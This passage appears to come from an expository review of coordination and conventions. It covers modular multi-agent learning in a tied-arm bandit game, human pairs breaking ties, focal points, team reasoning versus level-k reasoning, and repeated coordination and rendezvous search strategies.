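Multiplying the two modules' probabilities lets the partner module break ties without easily overriding the task module where the rules are clear. Suppose that in context 1 the task module gives arms 1 and 5 a probability of one half each, and the partner module gives arm 1 nine times the probability of arm 5. The product gives arm 1 a probability of 0.9. In context 3, suppose the task module gives arm 3 a probability of 0.99 and arm 7 a probability of 0.01, while the partner module gives arm 7 nine times the probability of arm 3. The product still gives arm 3 a probability of about 0.92.

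The architecture does not guarantee this division of labour. The task module could give every arm the same probability and leave each partner module to learn the rules as well as the convention. The policies would be just as good with the training partners, but a new partner module would have to learn the rules from the beginning. The Stanford AI Lab's account of the method gives this as the reason for adding a penalty during training:

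D(s) = Σ_a | g^t(a|s) − (1/n) Σ_i π_i(a|s) |

The second term is the average of the agent's policies towards its n training partners. The penalty is zero when the task module's probabilities equal this average, and it grows with the difference between them. If half the partners pull arm 1 in context 1 and half pull arm 5, the average is one half for each of these two arms. A task module that spread its probability evenly over all eight arms would have a penalty of 1.5. Training minimises the usual reinforcement-learning loss plus λ times the average of D(s), where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

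The task module thus learns what to do with an unknown partner from the same population. For a new partner, the agent keeps the task module, initializes a new partner module and trains both. If the new module begins with roughly equal probabilities for all arms, the agent immediately pulls the correct arm in untied contexts and tries only the good arms in tied ones.

An agent that starts from the average can score lower at the first meeting than one that always pulls the most common arm. If 70% of partners pull arm 1, an agent that pulls it 70% of the time matches a new partner with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, while an agent that always pulls arm 1 matches with probability 0.7. Starting from the average leads a learner to try both arms, which is useful if it will play many rounds with the same partner.

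Shih and colleagues also prove a result for an agent that always answers a given partner action with one fixed action of its own. For such an agent, the average best response in a context is a sufficient statistic for the distribution of best responses across partners, meaning that it keeps all the relevant information (Lemma 1).

If each partner calls for exactly one arm, the best response to a partner is that arm. Averaging the best responses over all partners therefore gives each arm a probability equal to the share of partners who call for it.

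The condition matters because averages can hide differences between mixed responses. Suppose the best response is arm 1 for half the partners in one population and arm 5 for the other half, while in another population the best response to every partner is to toss a coin between the two arms. The average response is the same in both, but only the first population gives an agent a reason to find out which kind of partner it has. This problem doesn't arise in the bandit game, because each good arm has a single best reply.

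The lemma covers one context at a time. In a game with four ties, two populations of partners can have the same average in every context but different numbers of conventions. If each partner settles each tie independently at random, there are 16 conventions. If half the partners always take the lower-numbered good arm and half always take the higher-numbered one, there are only two. The task module's averages don't capture how a partner's choices in different contexts are related, and knowing this would let the agent learn the second population's conventions faster.

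### Tests with new partners and altered tasks

Shih and colleagues tested the method with hand-designed partners and with partners produced by self-play. Each hand-designed partner chose one good arm in each context and stuck to it, with choices spread evenly across the group. They trained with 4 hand-designed or 10 self-play partners and tested with new groups of the same sizes.

In a game with four ties, four partners can demonstrate at most 4 of the 16 conventions. But in every context, two of them can take one good arm and two the other, which is enough for the task module to learn the averages. The training group therefore doesn't have to grow with the number of conventions. Self-play partners usually split less evenly. If each run settles each tie at random, ten partners divide five to five in a given context only about a quarter of the time.

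Shih and colleagues compared the method with three alternatives. One trained a single network on all the partners at once. Another used separate modules but no penalty. The third was First-Order MAML, which trains a network's starting weights so that the network can learn a new task in a few updates.

The modular method with the penalty generally adapted best to new partners, including partners that copied choices people had made in a separate experiment. With λ = 0.5, the task module's probabilities closely matched the true averages. Even with λ = 0, they were closer than those of the networks without modules, so the architecture alone encourages some separation. Shih and colleagues could not tell whether restricting z to a few numbers helped.

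They then tested whether conventions still work when the task changes. In each untied context, they moved the prize from arm i to arm i + 4, and they left the tied contexts unchanged. With m = 2, for example, the good arm changed from 3 to 7 in context 3 and from 4 to 8 in context 4. They retrained the task module with half of the old partners, keeping those partners' modules fixed. Then they combined the retrained task module with the modules of the other half, with whom the agent had never played the altered task.

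The method scored higher in these new combinations than the modular network without the penalty. A partner module trained without the penalty may have learned part of the old task's rules, which remain when the task module is replaced. Shih and colleagues call this setting zero-shot coordination, but the agent has already trained with the partner, and only the combination of partner and task is new.

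The test excludes the hardest version of the game, m = 4, because that version has no untied contexts to alter. The partners were hand-designed to keep their old choices in the tied contexts, so the experiment shows that the agent can retain a convention when its partner does, but not that partners will. It also doesn't test what happens when a task introduces a new tie, such as one between arms 2 and 7.

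### Habits that cover many contexts

The model represents a convention as something like a lookup table, with a separate entry for each context and list of values. Eight arms form 28 pairs, so a partner who might face a tie between any two arms in any of four contexts would need 112 separate choices. A person is more likely to have a habit that settles all 112 at once, such as "take the leftmost good arm", which Shih and colleagues mention as an example of a convention.

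Suppose the arms are numbered, and each stranger is equally likely to always take the lower-numbered good arm or always take the higher-numbered one. Two strangers still match half the time in each tied context, so their average score remains 1 − m/8. But they now match either in all the tied contexts or in none. With four ties, the chances of a perfect score and of a zero score both rise from 1/16 to 1/2.

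The larger effect is on learning. After one tied context, a player who knows that the partner has one of these habits can predict the partner's choices in all the others. The expected number of misses is one half for any number m of tied contexts, compared with m/2 when choices are independent.

A player may not know whether the partner has a habit. Suppose the partner is equally likely to have one or to settle each tie independently. If the partner takes the lower-numbered arm in the first tied context, they will do so again in the next with probability 0.75. After two such choices the probability is 0.83, and after three it is 0.9. Acting as if the partner has a habit doesn't lower the player's chance of matching, because if there is no habit, the player still matches half the time.

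A partner's habit is harder to identify when several habits fit the same evidence. Suppose the partner pulls arm 5 in context 1. "Take the higher-numbered arm" implies arm 8 in context 4, while "stay as close as possible to the last arm" implies arm 4. In context 2, both habits imply arm 6, so seeing the partner pull it would not reveal which habit the partner has. A habit such as "prefer even numbers" cannot break the tie in this game, because arms i and i + 4 are either both odd or both even.

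People seem to apply past successes to new problems. In *The emergence of salience* (Alberti, Hargreaves Heap and Sugden, 2011), participants played a series of similar but not identical coordination games. They did no better than chance at first, but their success then rose to about the level people reach in one-off games with an obvious focal point. They seemed to choose actions resembling those that had worked before, and different groups settled on different ideas of what counted as similar. This is evidence against the assumption of uncorrelated choices, and it also shows that strangers from two such groups could generalize from the same experience in incompatible ways.

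In *Salience as an emergent property*, Alberti, Sugden and Tsutsui (2012) model players who pick actions similar to ones that worked in similar problems. In this model, conventions tend to form around similarities that people perceive reliably. The left-to-right order of the arms would be a good candidate for the basis of a convention, unless the partners see the arms in different orders.

Conventions about words carry over as well. In *Ad hoc conventions generalize to new referents* (Ji, Bergey and colleagues, 2025), 151 pairs of people played a game in which one partner described a tangram, an abstract figure made of simple geometric shapes, so that the other could pick it out of ten. Before and after the game, each person described 20 other figures that the pair never discussed. The partners' descriptions of these figures became more alike after the game, and their wording carried over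 more strongly to figures that looked more like the ones they had discussed.

The average change was small, about 0.03 on a measure of similarity in meaning. There was also only moderate evidence that repeating a figure in the game made its name spread further than mentioning it once. Descriptions also differ from the arms of a bandit because a figure that resembles a walking man gives both partners a reason to use the word "man". The earlier *Semantic uncertainty guides the extension of conventions to new referents* (2023) found more transfer for figures that were easy to name, while Ji and colleagues found transfer for both easy and hard figures.

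### Learning habits from earlier partners

An agent can exploit such correlations if it has met enough partners to know which choices tend to go together. In *CooT*, Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on records of partners with different hidden preferences. Given some past games with a partner and a new situation, the network learns to predict the best response to that partner. The training program draws the new situation independently of the past games, so the network cannot just continue a recorded game and has to infer from behaviour in some situations what the partner will do in others.

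With a new partner, the network adds each finished game to its input and leaves its weights unchanged. Wang and colleagues tested it on a football simulation and on Overcooked, a video game in which players share a kitchen. It adapted within a handful of games and outperformed methods that retrain the network for each partner. They note that such retraining can take thousands or even millions of games. In the bandit game, a learner needs only one observation per tie if it starts with the information that each partner has one fixed arm per context. Ordinary retraining starts without that information, so it needs more games.

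*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) describes a method that groups recorded behaviour into clusters, each representing a broad strategy, and trains an agent to respond to each cluster. During play, the agent estimates which cluster fits its partner and can revise that estimate if the partner changes strategy. In the bandit game with two habits, there would be two clusters, and the agent could tell them apart from one tied context. If partners settled each tie independently, the number of clusters would grow with the number of conventions, and the method would lose its advantage.

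Agents trained on varied tasks still need to learn about partners. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, used a foraging game in which two agents must reach the same one of two goals and stay there. They trained agents by self-play on many goal placements. The agents handled new placements well with familiar partners but did worse with new partners. Their conventions covered placements they had never seen, which would be impossible if they had a separate entry for each placement.

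Zhang and colleagues then trained another agent with a population of these self-play agents, again across many placements. It scored about twice as high as the self-play agents when both the partner and the placement were new. To help it learn about its partners, they also trained it to predict the next state of the game, which depends partly on what the partner does. In Overcooked, they could estimate a partner's general skill level from the agent's internal activity, but not the finer details of what a particular partner intended. They leave it to future work to separate information about the partner from information about the environment, as Shih and colleagues did with their modules.

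An agent can also carry knowledge of a partner between tasks by estimating what the partner can do. In *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues (2026) represent a partner as a list of abilities, each present or absent. Their agent simulates how a joint task would go under different lists and keeps those that best explain what it observed. In a household simulation, the agent identified a partner's hidden limitations after a few tasks.

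Ties make this inference harder. A partner who always pulls arm 1 and never arm 5 may be following a convention or unable to reach arm 5. Tisnikar and colleagues collected 225 games of Overcooked from 15 people and found that a single predicted plan often failed to match what a capable person did. Comparing the observations with a varied set of plausible plans gave substantially better estimates of ability.

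### Partners who also adapt

All these savings depend on a partner who behaves predictably. The one-observation rule fails if the partner is also trying to follow the player. *NestRL* (2026) makes the general point that when there are several conventions and both sides adapt, play may not settle on any of them. The agent then has to consider how its actions will change what the partner does next.

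*ConventionPlay* tested agents in a twenty-round matching game in which all the conventions were equally good and agents could see their partner's choices from the last three rounds. An agent trained with a varied population of self-play partners had a normalised score of 95 with partners who stuck to one convention and 66 with partners who could adapt to only some conventions. An agent whose training had also included partners of the second kind scored 95 with the first kind and 86 with the second.

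An agent also has a reason to resist copying its partner when the partner can adapt and some conventions score higher than others. Most of the agents in *ConventionPlay* matched a fixed partner within one to three rounds. The agent trained with adaptive partners kept trying other actions for three to six rounds, in case the partner could switch to something better. In a version of the game where every convention had a different value, this lowered its score with fixed partners slightly, to 36.6, compared with about 37.4 for the best alternative agent. With adaptive partners, it scored 52.6 and the best alternative scored 48.1.

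## How pairs of people handled tied choices

The calculations for the bandit game assume that strangers choose at random between tied arms, and that partners who have found a convention keep to it. Shih and colleagues tested how far these assumptions hold for people. They recruited 23 pairs, put the partners in separate rooms and had them play a small online version of the game with three contexts and four arms.

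Each pair had five tries at three training contexts. After every try, the partners saw which arm each had pulled, and had no other way to communicate. The same partners then went straight on to three test contexts. Context A had a single good arm, which moved between training and test. Context B had two good arms in both parts, but not the same two. Context C kept the same two good arms throughout.

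These counts come from the individual results that Shih and colleagues list. A pair succeeds if both partners pull the same good arm.

| Context | Good arms | Successes on first try | Successes on fifth try | Arms agreed on by the fifth try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train-A | 1 | 22 of 23 | 23 of 23 | 23 on arm 1 |
| Train-B | 3 and 4 | 9 of 23 | 23 of 23 | 16 on arm 3, 7 on arm 4 |
| Train-C | 2 and 4 | 13 of 23 | 22 of 23 | 18 on arm 2, 4 on arm 4 |
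| Test-A | 3 | 21 of 23 | 23 of 23 | 23 on arm 3 |
| Test-B | 1 and 2 | 11 of 23 | 22 of 23 | 13 on arm 1, 9 on arm 2 |
| Test-C | 2 and 4 | 22 of 23 | 22 of 23 | 18 on arm 2, 4 on arm 4 |

### First tries

If partners pick at random between two good arms, 11.5 of 23 pairs should succeed on average. On the three ties that were new to the players, 9, 13 and 11 pairs succeeded. In 23 tosses of a fair coin, the number of heads falls between 7 and 16 about 97% of the time, so all three counts are consistent with chance. Chance would rarely produce the 22 successes in Test-C, because a fair coin gives 22 or more heads in only about one in 350,000 sets of 23 tosses.

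Twenty-three pairs are enough to detect a difference that large, but not a small one. The 11 successes in Test-B are compatible with a true success rate from about 27% to 69%. If people matched 60% of the time, only about one in eight studies of this size would have 17 or more successes, the number needed to clearly distinguish the result from chance.

Success rates near one half can also occur when most players prefer the same arm. On the first try in Train-C, 32 of the 46 players pulled arm 2, 11 pulled arm 4 and 3 pulled an arm that paid nothing. Two people drawn at random from this group would match on a good arm only 53% of the time, so a preference has to be very widely shared before it helps strangers much.

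### Carrying a convention over to a new task

By the end of training, 22 pairs had agreed on an arm in context C. On the first test try, 21 of those pairs pulled it again. In the remaining pair, one partner switched to the other good arm, but by the fifth try both partners were back on the agreed arm.

Some of this success might have nothing to do with the partner. Since 18 of the 22 pairs had settled on arm 2, players who repeated their old choice would often have matched a stranger too. Players matched their own partners 95% of the time. If they had all changed partners before the test and repeated their old choices, they would have matched about 69% of the time. The experiment did not test this, so the 69% is a calculation, but it is a fairer baseline for the value of a shared history than the 50% expected from random choice.

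The comparison between Test-B and Test-C supports the same conclusion. Eleven pairs failed in Test-B and succeeded in Test-C, while no pair did the opposite. If the two contexts had been equally hard, the chance of all eleven differences going in the same direction would have been 1 in 1,024.

In Test-B, the pairs faced a tie between arms 1 and 2 for the first time, so they could not rely on memory alone. They had to extend an old convention, and their training supported more than one way to do it. Sixteen pairs had settled on the lower-numbered good arm in both training ties. The same rule would lead them to arm 1 in Test-B, but most of them had also just seen arm 2 succeed repeatedly in context C. Of the 32 players in these pairs, 13 chose arm 1, 17 chose arm 2 and 2 chose an arm that paid nothing. Only seven of the sixteen pairs succeeded.

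Four other pairs had settled on the higher-numbered arm in both training ties. Seven of those eight players chose arm 2, and three of the four pairs succeeded. These groups are far too small to establish much, but one would expect this pattern if partners with the same experience generalised from it in different ways.

Players sometimes made mistakes by following habits from training. On the first test try, players pulled a worthless arm six times, three in context A and three in context B. Each time, it was the arm their pair had settled on in that context during training. In one pair, both players chose arm 1 in Test-A, where only arm 3 gave a reward. Shih and colleagues' mathematical model rules out this kind of error, because its rational partners drop an arm once it stops giving rewards.

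### A lean to the left

The last column of the table shows another departure from the model, a lean towards the arm further to the left. Excluding Test-C, where pairs mostly repeated themselves, 47 of the 67 conventions that pairs reached in tied contexts used that arm. The lean is clearest in Train-C, where the split was 18 to 4. A fair coin would give a split at least that uneven in about one of every 230 sets of 22 flips. The 13 to 9 split in Test-B is consistent with chance.

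Pairs also tended to choose the same side from one tie to the next. Of the 22 that reached an agreement in all three of these ties, 13 chose the left-hand arm every time and 4 chose the right-hand arm every time. If they had settled each tie separately, with the same overall lean to the left, only about 8 pairs would have chosen the same side every time. The assumption that a partner's choice in one context doesn't help predict the next is therefore wrong here, and this consistency ought to make learning faster.

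In Test-B, four of the consistently left-hand pairs matched on arm 2 at the first try but had moved to arm 1 by the fifth, even though no other choice could have been worth more. The published results cover only the first and fifth tries, so we can only guess why they switched. Perhaps they preferred a convention they could state as one rule.

The arms had equal payoffs, but players could still tell them apart by their order from left to right.

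### Focal points

Schelling studied this ability to coordinate using features that don't affect the payoffs. In his best-known example, two strangers have to meet in New York but have not agreed on a time or place. According to the American Economic Association, many of the students he informally surveyed chose noon under the clock in Grand Central Station. Schelling told Region Focus (2005) that he designed the exercise to find out whether people could coordinate without communicating.

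A focal point need not be the option people like best. Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994), in *The Nature of Salience*, distinguished the two by asking two groups the same questions, such as "name any flower". People in one group answered however they liked, while those in the other tried to give the same answer as an unknown partner in the room. Geurts (2015), in *Common salience*, lists the most frequent answers in each group.

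| Question | Top answer when answering freely | Top answer when trying to match |
|---|---|---|
| Any flower | Rose, 35.2% | Rose, 66.7% |
| Any year | 1971, 8.0% | 1990, 61.1% |
| Any colour | Blue, 38.6% | Red, 58.9% |
| Any positive number | 7, 11.4% | 1, 40.0% |

The chance that two random members of a group give the same answer is the sum of the squares of each answer's share. Counting only the listed answers, this chance rises from about 16% in the free group to 47% in the matching group for flowers, from about 2% to 39% for years, and from 3% to 21% for numbers.

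Two people trying to name the same flower, with no list to choose from, did about as well as the 23 pairs did with two good arms. In the lever game, players who choose at random always do worse when more options are tied. This need not be true of people, because an added option can have a name that everybody thinks of, whereas "left" and "right" are about equally obvious answers to a choice between two arms.

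Hargreaves Heap, Rojo Arjona and Sugden (2017) directly tested the effect of the number of options in *Coordination when there are restricted and unrestricted options*. A hundred students tried to match a partner's answer in 16 categories, including fruits, sports and metals. In half the categories they could give any answer, and in the other half they had to choose from the five most popular answers in a pilot. Each student saw the five options in a separately shuffled order, so a rule like "take the leftmost" could not help them match.

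Averaged over the categories, the chance that two students agreed was 45% when they answered freely and 41% when they chose from five options. Random choice among five would give 20%. Free answers produced more agreement in six categories, although only two of those differences are significant at the usual 5% level. Metals were the one clear exception. Students given a list of five converged on gold and agreed 57% of the time, compared with 24% when they could name any metal.

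The students seem to have looked for different things in the two versions. They most often chose London when they could name any city, but Norwich, where the experiment took place, when they had a list of five. Hargreaves Heap and colleagues also asked people to apply seven rules for picking an option that stands out, such as "choose your favourite", "choose the best known" and "choose the least similar". If everyone had used the same rule, whichever it was, they would have agreed more often on the short lists than in free answers. But people used the rules in different proportions when they had a list, and this cancelled the advantage. Estimates based on those proportions came close to the observed rates of agreement but predicted only marginally more agreement for free answers, so the explanation is incomplete.

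The rule "choose the least similar", or odd-one-out, can be harder to apply when the options come from a list. In the set 1, 2, 3, 7, 9, three numbers could be the odd one out, because 1 is the lowest, 9 is the highest and 2 is the only even number. Among all the positive numbers, there is no highest and there are endless even ones, which leaves 1. The rule is useless with two tied arms, because they differ from each other equally.

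### Why people choose what stands out

Geurts discusses the philosopher Margaret Gilbert's objection to the idea that choosing a focal point is rational. Gilbert argues that an option is not worth choosing just because it stands out. A player has a reason to choose it only if the partner is likely to choose it too, and the partner is in the same position, so each player's reason depends on the other's without end. Geurts replies that everyday reasoning never meets such a strict standard, and that it is rational to allow for a partner who reasons as imperfectly as oneself.

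Economists have developed two main accounts of how people get out of this regress. One is cognitive hierarchy theory, or level-k reasoning, which starts with level-0 players, who follow their first inclination without thinking about their partner. A level-1 player chooses the best response to level 0, a level-2 player responds to players at lower levels, and so on. If most people would name a rose without thinking, a level-1 player names a rose, and so do players at every higher level.

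The other account is team reasoning. Each player asks "what should we do?" instead of "what should I do, given what my partner will do?" They look for the rule that would give the pair the best result if both followed it, then carry out their own part. This avoids a regress because the players can compare joint plans without first predicting each other's choices.

The two accounts often predict the same choice, so the most informative cases are those in which people's first inclinations differ from the option that is easiest to single out. When people in the free group were asked for a number, 7 was the most common answer and only 4.5% chose 1, so a level-1 player who knew those shares would answer 7. In the matching group, 40% answered 1 and 14.4% answered 7, which looks more like a search for a number with a unique property, such as being the first or the lowest. However, the result could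 still fit cognitive hierarchy theory, which concerns what players believe about others' inclinations, because people may have overestimated how many others were inclined to write 1.

Hargreaves Heap and colleagues point to similar results from earlier experiments. People chose glass from a set that also contained diamond, emerald and sapphire, and they chose Mannheim when the other cities were Berlin, Brussels, Lisbon and Madrid. Probably few people's first inclination is to choose a piece of glass over a diamond.

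Payoffs can separate the accounts more sharply. Suppose the lever game has nine levers that pay 1 and one that pays 0.9, and level-0 players pull any of the ten at random. A level-1 player would earn 0.1 on average from a lever worth 1 and 0.09 from the 0.9 lever, so they pick one of the nine. The 0.9 lever earns nothing with a level-1 partner, so level-2 players also pick one of the nine, as do players at every higher level. Team reasoners pull the 0.9 lever, because they earn 0.9 if both pull it and 0.11 on average if both pick among the nine at random.

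Even this test depends on what level-0 players do. If more than about 11% of them pick the odd lever, every higher level will choose it too. An experimenter therefore needs evidence of people's first inclinations, such as the answers of a group that isn't trying to match. People also seem less inclined to reason as a team when the unique option has a lower payoff than each of the others, as the 0.9 lever does.

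*Explaining Focal Points* (Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues, 2010) tested team reasoning against cognitive hierarchy theory in two experiments, with tasks based on words and on numbers. One experiment strongly supported team reasoning and the other supported cognitive hierarchy theory, so it is risky to assume that people have one fixed method for breaking ties.

A player who expects the partner to choose at random and tries to limit losses could make the same choice as a team reasoner. Suppose that matching on X or Y earns 10 points, matching on Z earns 9, and any mismatch earns 0. Against a random partner, X and Y each earn 3.3 on average and Z earns 3, so a cautious individual avoids Z, while a team reasoner chooses it. If players instead lose 4 points for a mismatch between X and Y, those options each earn only 2 on average, and both kinds of player choose Z.

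*Focal points revisited* (2014) describes an experiment that varied the losses from mismatches to distinguish between these explanations. On the whole, the choices fitted team reasoning better. When the tasks became harder, some players seemed to respond as if their partner were choosing at random, but this was a minor feature of the results.

None of these theories helps the 23 pairs much on the first try. A team reasoner facing arms 3 and 4 sees that "both go left" and "both go right" are equally good plans, so the tie between arms becomes a tie between rules. A level-1 player would need to know which way most people lean. On the first try in Train-B, the players split 27 to 17 between the two good arms, which is too weak a lean to help much, even for someone who had guessed its direction.

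## Repeated attempts: how a first miss can break a tie

The 23 pairs in Shih and colleagues' experiment did no better than chance on their first try at each new tie, but by the fifth try almost all of them had a convention. Repetition helps because both partners remember the same misses. Those misses can set one tied action apart from the others, even if the partners have no shared names for their actions.

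### Distinctions made by history

Crawford and Haller (1990), in *Learning How to Cooperate*, studied players with identical preferences who play repeatedly and see their partner's action after each round. In the version relevant here, the players have no common names for the actions. One player's lever 3 may be lever 8 on the partner's list, so a plan to pull "lever 3" is useless. But each player can see which lever the partner pulled and find it on their own list, so "the lever that neither of us has pulled" can pick out the same lever for both.

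Haller and Crawford call strategies within this limit attainable, and they looked for the best ones. Goyal and Janssen (1996), in *Can We Rationally Learn to Coordinate?*, give the two conditions for attainability. A player must treat indistinguishable actions alike, and players in indistinguishable positions must use the same strategy. In the first round, players must therefore pull each of the k levers with probability 1/k, as in the one-round lever game. From the second round on, they may treat two levers differently if the levers have different histories.

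A miss doesn't always help the players coordinate, because both must use the same strategy. After a miss, each player can tell "my lever" from "my partner's lever", but if both follow the rule "go to your partner's lever", they swap levers and miss again. Pedestrians do the same when they block each other, step aside in the same direction and block each other again. *The Optimal Way to Play the Most Difficult Repeated Coordination Games* (Kuusisto and Rönnholm, 2021) mentions a humorous name for this, the "pavement tango".

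### How long the first match takes

With two levers, a miss means each lever has been pulled once, by one player, so nothing yet distinguishes the levers. Suppose each player repeats their choice with probability s and otherwise switches. They match if exactly one of them switches, which happens with probability 2s(1 − s). This is highest at s = 1/2, where it equals 1/2. Two players can therefore do no better than toss a coin every round, and their first match takes 2 rounds on average.

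A third lever makes the task easier. The players match in the first round with probability 1/3. If they miss, they have used two of the three levers, and both can choose the remaining one in the next round. They need (1/3 × 1) + (2/3 × 2) = 5/3 rounds on average, and never more than two.

When there are many levers, the unused ones are still tied with each other, so it is better to go back to the two that the players have already pulled. Kuusisto and Rönnholm call this rule wait-or-move. Each player tosses a coin every round to decide between their own first lever and their partner's. The coin tosses take two more rounds on average, so the total is

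1 + (1 − 1/k) × 2 = 3 − 2/k

The players need 2.8 rounds on average with ten levers and 2.98 with a hundred. The average never reaches three because, after a first-round miss, they only have to settle a tie between two levers.

Kuusisto and Rönnholm proved which rule gives the lowest average for every k. The table compares two ways to continue after a first miss. The middle columns give the average number of further rounds, and the last gives the best average for the whole game.

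| Levers (k) | Both return to used levers | Both try unused levers | Best average in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | not possible | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 1.67 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 2 | 1.67 | 2.33 |
| 6 | 2 | at least 2.13 | 2.67 |
| 10 | 2 | at least 2.31 | 2.8 |

Each added lever lowers the chance of a match in a single round, but over several rounds, going from two levers to three or from four to five makes the first match come sooner. With five levers, the players who miss in the first round then choose among the three that neither has used. They match a third of the time, and if they miss again, only one unused lever remains.

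Kuusisto and Rönnholm show that wait-or-move takes fewer than three rounds on average in every two-player game with only wins and losses, not just the lever game, as long as each action can win with some partner action. The matching game is the slowest game of its size, except when each player has three actions.

These averages also fit the human results. If partners toss coins over two good arms until they match, then keep choosing that arm, they should still miss on the fifth try one time in 32. Shih and colleagues' 23 pairs faced three new ties each, so we would expect about 2.2 failures in 69 ties, and there were 2. This doesn't show that people were tossing coins, since they could also tell left from right.

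### Making a useful precedent

A miss is most useful when it leaves one lever with a unique history. Haller and Crawford found games in which players should sometimes choose an action that is worse than another no matter what the partner does, because this may create such a unique history.

For example, suppose there are a hundred tied levers and a blank one that never gives a reward. If one player pulls the blank lever and the other pulls a real one, that real lever is the only tied lever anyone has pulled, so both can choose it in the next round. Suppose each player begins by pulling the blank lever with probability 0.4. They start again if both pull it, and use wait-or-move if they pull two different real levers. The first match then takes about 2.6 rounds on average instead of 2.98. Pulling the blank lever gives up only a one-in-a-hundred chance of matching in that round.

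An extra player can also create a useful precedent. Three players with two levers all match in the first round only a quarter of the time, compared with half the time for two players. But if they miss, two of them have pulled one lever and the third has pulled the other, so all three can go to the majority's lever. They need an average of (1/4 × 1) + (3/4 × 2) = 1.75 rounds, while two players need an average of 2. With any odd number of players N, the average is 2 − 1/2^(N−1). This assumes that they all go with the majority. Going with the minority would work equally well, so the players still have to agree on which to follow.

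### Certain success or a low average

Wait-or-move can take any number of rounds, because the coin flips can keep producing mismatches. With seven levers, pairs take 2.71 rounds on average to match, but about 11% still haven't matched after four rounds.

Kuusisto and Rönnholm's other rule, loop avoidance, guarantees a match if the number of levers is odd. Players pull only levers that nobody has pulled before. Each miss uses up two of them, so if the players keep missing, eventually one is left and both pull it. With seven levers, a match takes at most four rounds, and three on average. No attainable rule can guarantee a match when the number of levers is even, because the players may mirror each other's choices every round, using up the levers in pairs.

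### When players learn only that they missed

The average stays below three rounds because the players can see where their partner went. If they learn only that they missed, picking at random takes k rounds on average, since each round succeeds with probability 1/k. They can still remember their own picks, and mathematicians have studied for decades how much that helps.

Weber's *The Rendezvous Problem* traces the question to a puzzle that Steve Alpern posed in 1976. Two people are in separate rooms, each with n telephones scattered about, and hidden wires connect the telephones in pairs. At every step, each person picks up a telephone and says "hello". How soon can they expect to pick up a connected pair? In Alpern's other version, two friends agree to meet at the Mozart Café in Vienna but discover on arrival that several cafés have that name, and each friend can visit only one a day.

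The task is easy if the friends have agreed on roles. One stays put while the other visits each café in turn, and they meet in (n + 1)/2 days on average. *Codes, Lower Bounds, and Phase Transitions in the Symmetric Rendezvous Problem* (Dani, Hayes and colleagues, 2016) recounts a short proof that no plan is faster on average. Because the friends have no shared labels, they meet on any given day with probability 1/n. The chance that they have met by day t is therefore at most t/n, and the plan with roles reaches this limit every day.

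Without roles, both friends might stay put or both might search. In *The rendezvous problem on discrete locations*, Anderson and Weber (1990) proposed that each friend choose a role at random. If they miss each other on the first day, each one stays put for the next n − 1 days with probability p, and otherwise tours the other n − 1 places in random order. If they still haven't met, they choose again. For large n, the best p is about 0.25, and they take about 0.829n days on average to meet.

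With p near 0.25, each block succeeds about 73% of the time. The friends choose different roles about 37% of the time and are then sure to meet during the block. They both tour about 57% of the time, and their independent tours cross in about 63% of those cases. In the remaining 6% of blocks, both stay and almost certainly miss each other.

The strategy is optimal for two places, where p is 1/2 and the average is 2 days. Anderson and Weber also claimed a proof for three places, but it contained an error, and Weber found a correct one only in 2006. With three places, the best p is 1/3 and the average is 8/3 days. (Weber gives 5/2 because he starts counting when the friends are already in different places.) In *Ten Open Problems in Rendezvous Search*, Alpern (2013) reports Weber's result that the strategy is not optimal for four places, and lists the best strategy for four or more as an open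 problem.

| Places or levers | Players see each other's picks | Anderson–Weber strategy | Picking at random | Agreed roles, picks hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1.67 | 2.67 | 3 | 2 |
| 100 | 2.98 | about 83 | 100 | 50.5 |
| 1,000 | 2.998 | about 829 | 1,000 | 500.5 |

Seeing where the partner went makes no difference when there are only two places, because a player who misses already knows the partner chose the other one. With a thousand places, this information shortens the average wait by a factor of more than two hundred. Dani and colleagues proved that without it, no strategy that both players share can achieve an average wait below about 0.638n for large n, where n is the number of places, so the wait must grow in proportion to n.

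Dani and colleagues also asked how long the friends need to be nearly certain of meeting. They designed a strategy whose chance of failure within 4n steps shrinks towards zero as n grows, and proved that no multiple below 4 is enough. Under the Anderson–Weber strategy, by contrast, some fixed share of pairs will still be apart after any given multiple of n steps.

A rough count explains the number 4. Suppose each player spends half the time waiting and half searching, in unrelated patterns. In about a quarter of the steps, one particular player waits while the other searches. Searching every place takes n such steps, so the players need 4n steps in all. The advantage is mostly theoretical, because the proven limit on failures falls very slowly, in proportion to 1/log n, and after four blocks of the Anderson–Weber strategy, already only about 0.5% of pairs are still apart.

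Seeing traces of where a partner has been helps a lot, but less than seeing each move as it happens. Weber notes that if players can leave a message saying "I was here" in each place they visit, the average time falls to a multiple of √n. More elaborate messages can improve on this only by a constant factor.

### Whether people find the best rule

The theory assumes that players work out the best rule and follow it. Andreas Blume and Uri Gneezy tested this in *An Experimental Investigation of Optimal Learning in Coordination Games* (2000) by having people play a coordination game repeatedly. They found evidence of optimal learning when they limited both the mental demands of the task and the information available to players. Irrelevant information and a more complex task both hindered this learning. Even when only one strategy was optimal, people did not always use it.

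A later experiment tests whether this happens because players don't notice the best choice or because they doubt that their partner will. Blume and Gneezy (2010), in *Cognitive forward induction and coordination without common knowledge*, showed each participant a disc with five equal sectors, two black and three white. Two players won if they picked the same sector. The experimenters rotated the disc at random for each player and showed either the front or the back, so "the top sector" and "the one to the left of the black one" were useless as labels.

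One white sector was still unique. If the black sectors were apart, it was the one with a black sector on each side, and if they were side by side, it was the one opposite them. Two players always match if both pick this sector, half the time if both pick a black sector at random, and one time in five if both choose at random among all five.

When two players pick different sectors of a plain disc in the first round, those two sectors stand out, like the black ones. Exactly one other sector is equally far from both, so players who notice this can match in the second round by choosing it. They take 1.8 rounds on average, compared with 2.33 for five levers in no particular arrangement.

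Blume and Gneezy predicted that players who saw only black and white would pick a black sector. A player who noticed the unique sector would pick it only if enough partners were likely to notice it too. If a share q of partners pick it and the rest choose a black sector at random, a player wins with probability q by picking the unique sector and with probability (1 − q)/2 by picking a black one. The unique sector is the better choice when q is above one third.

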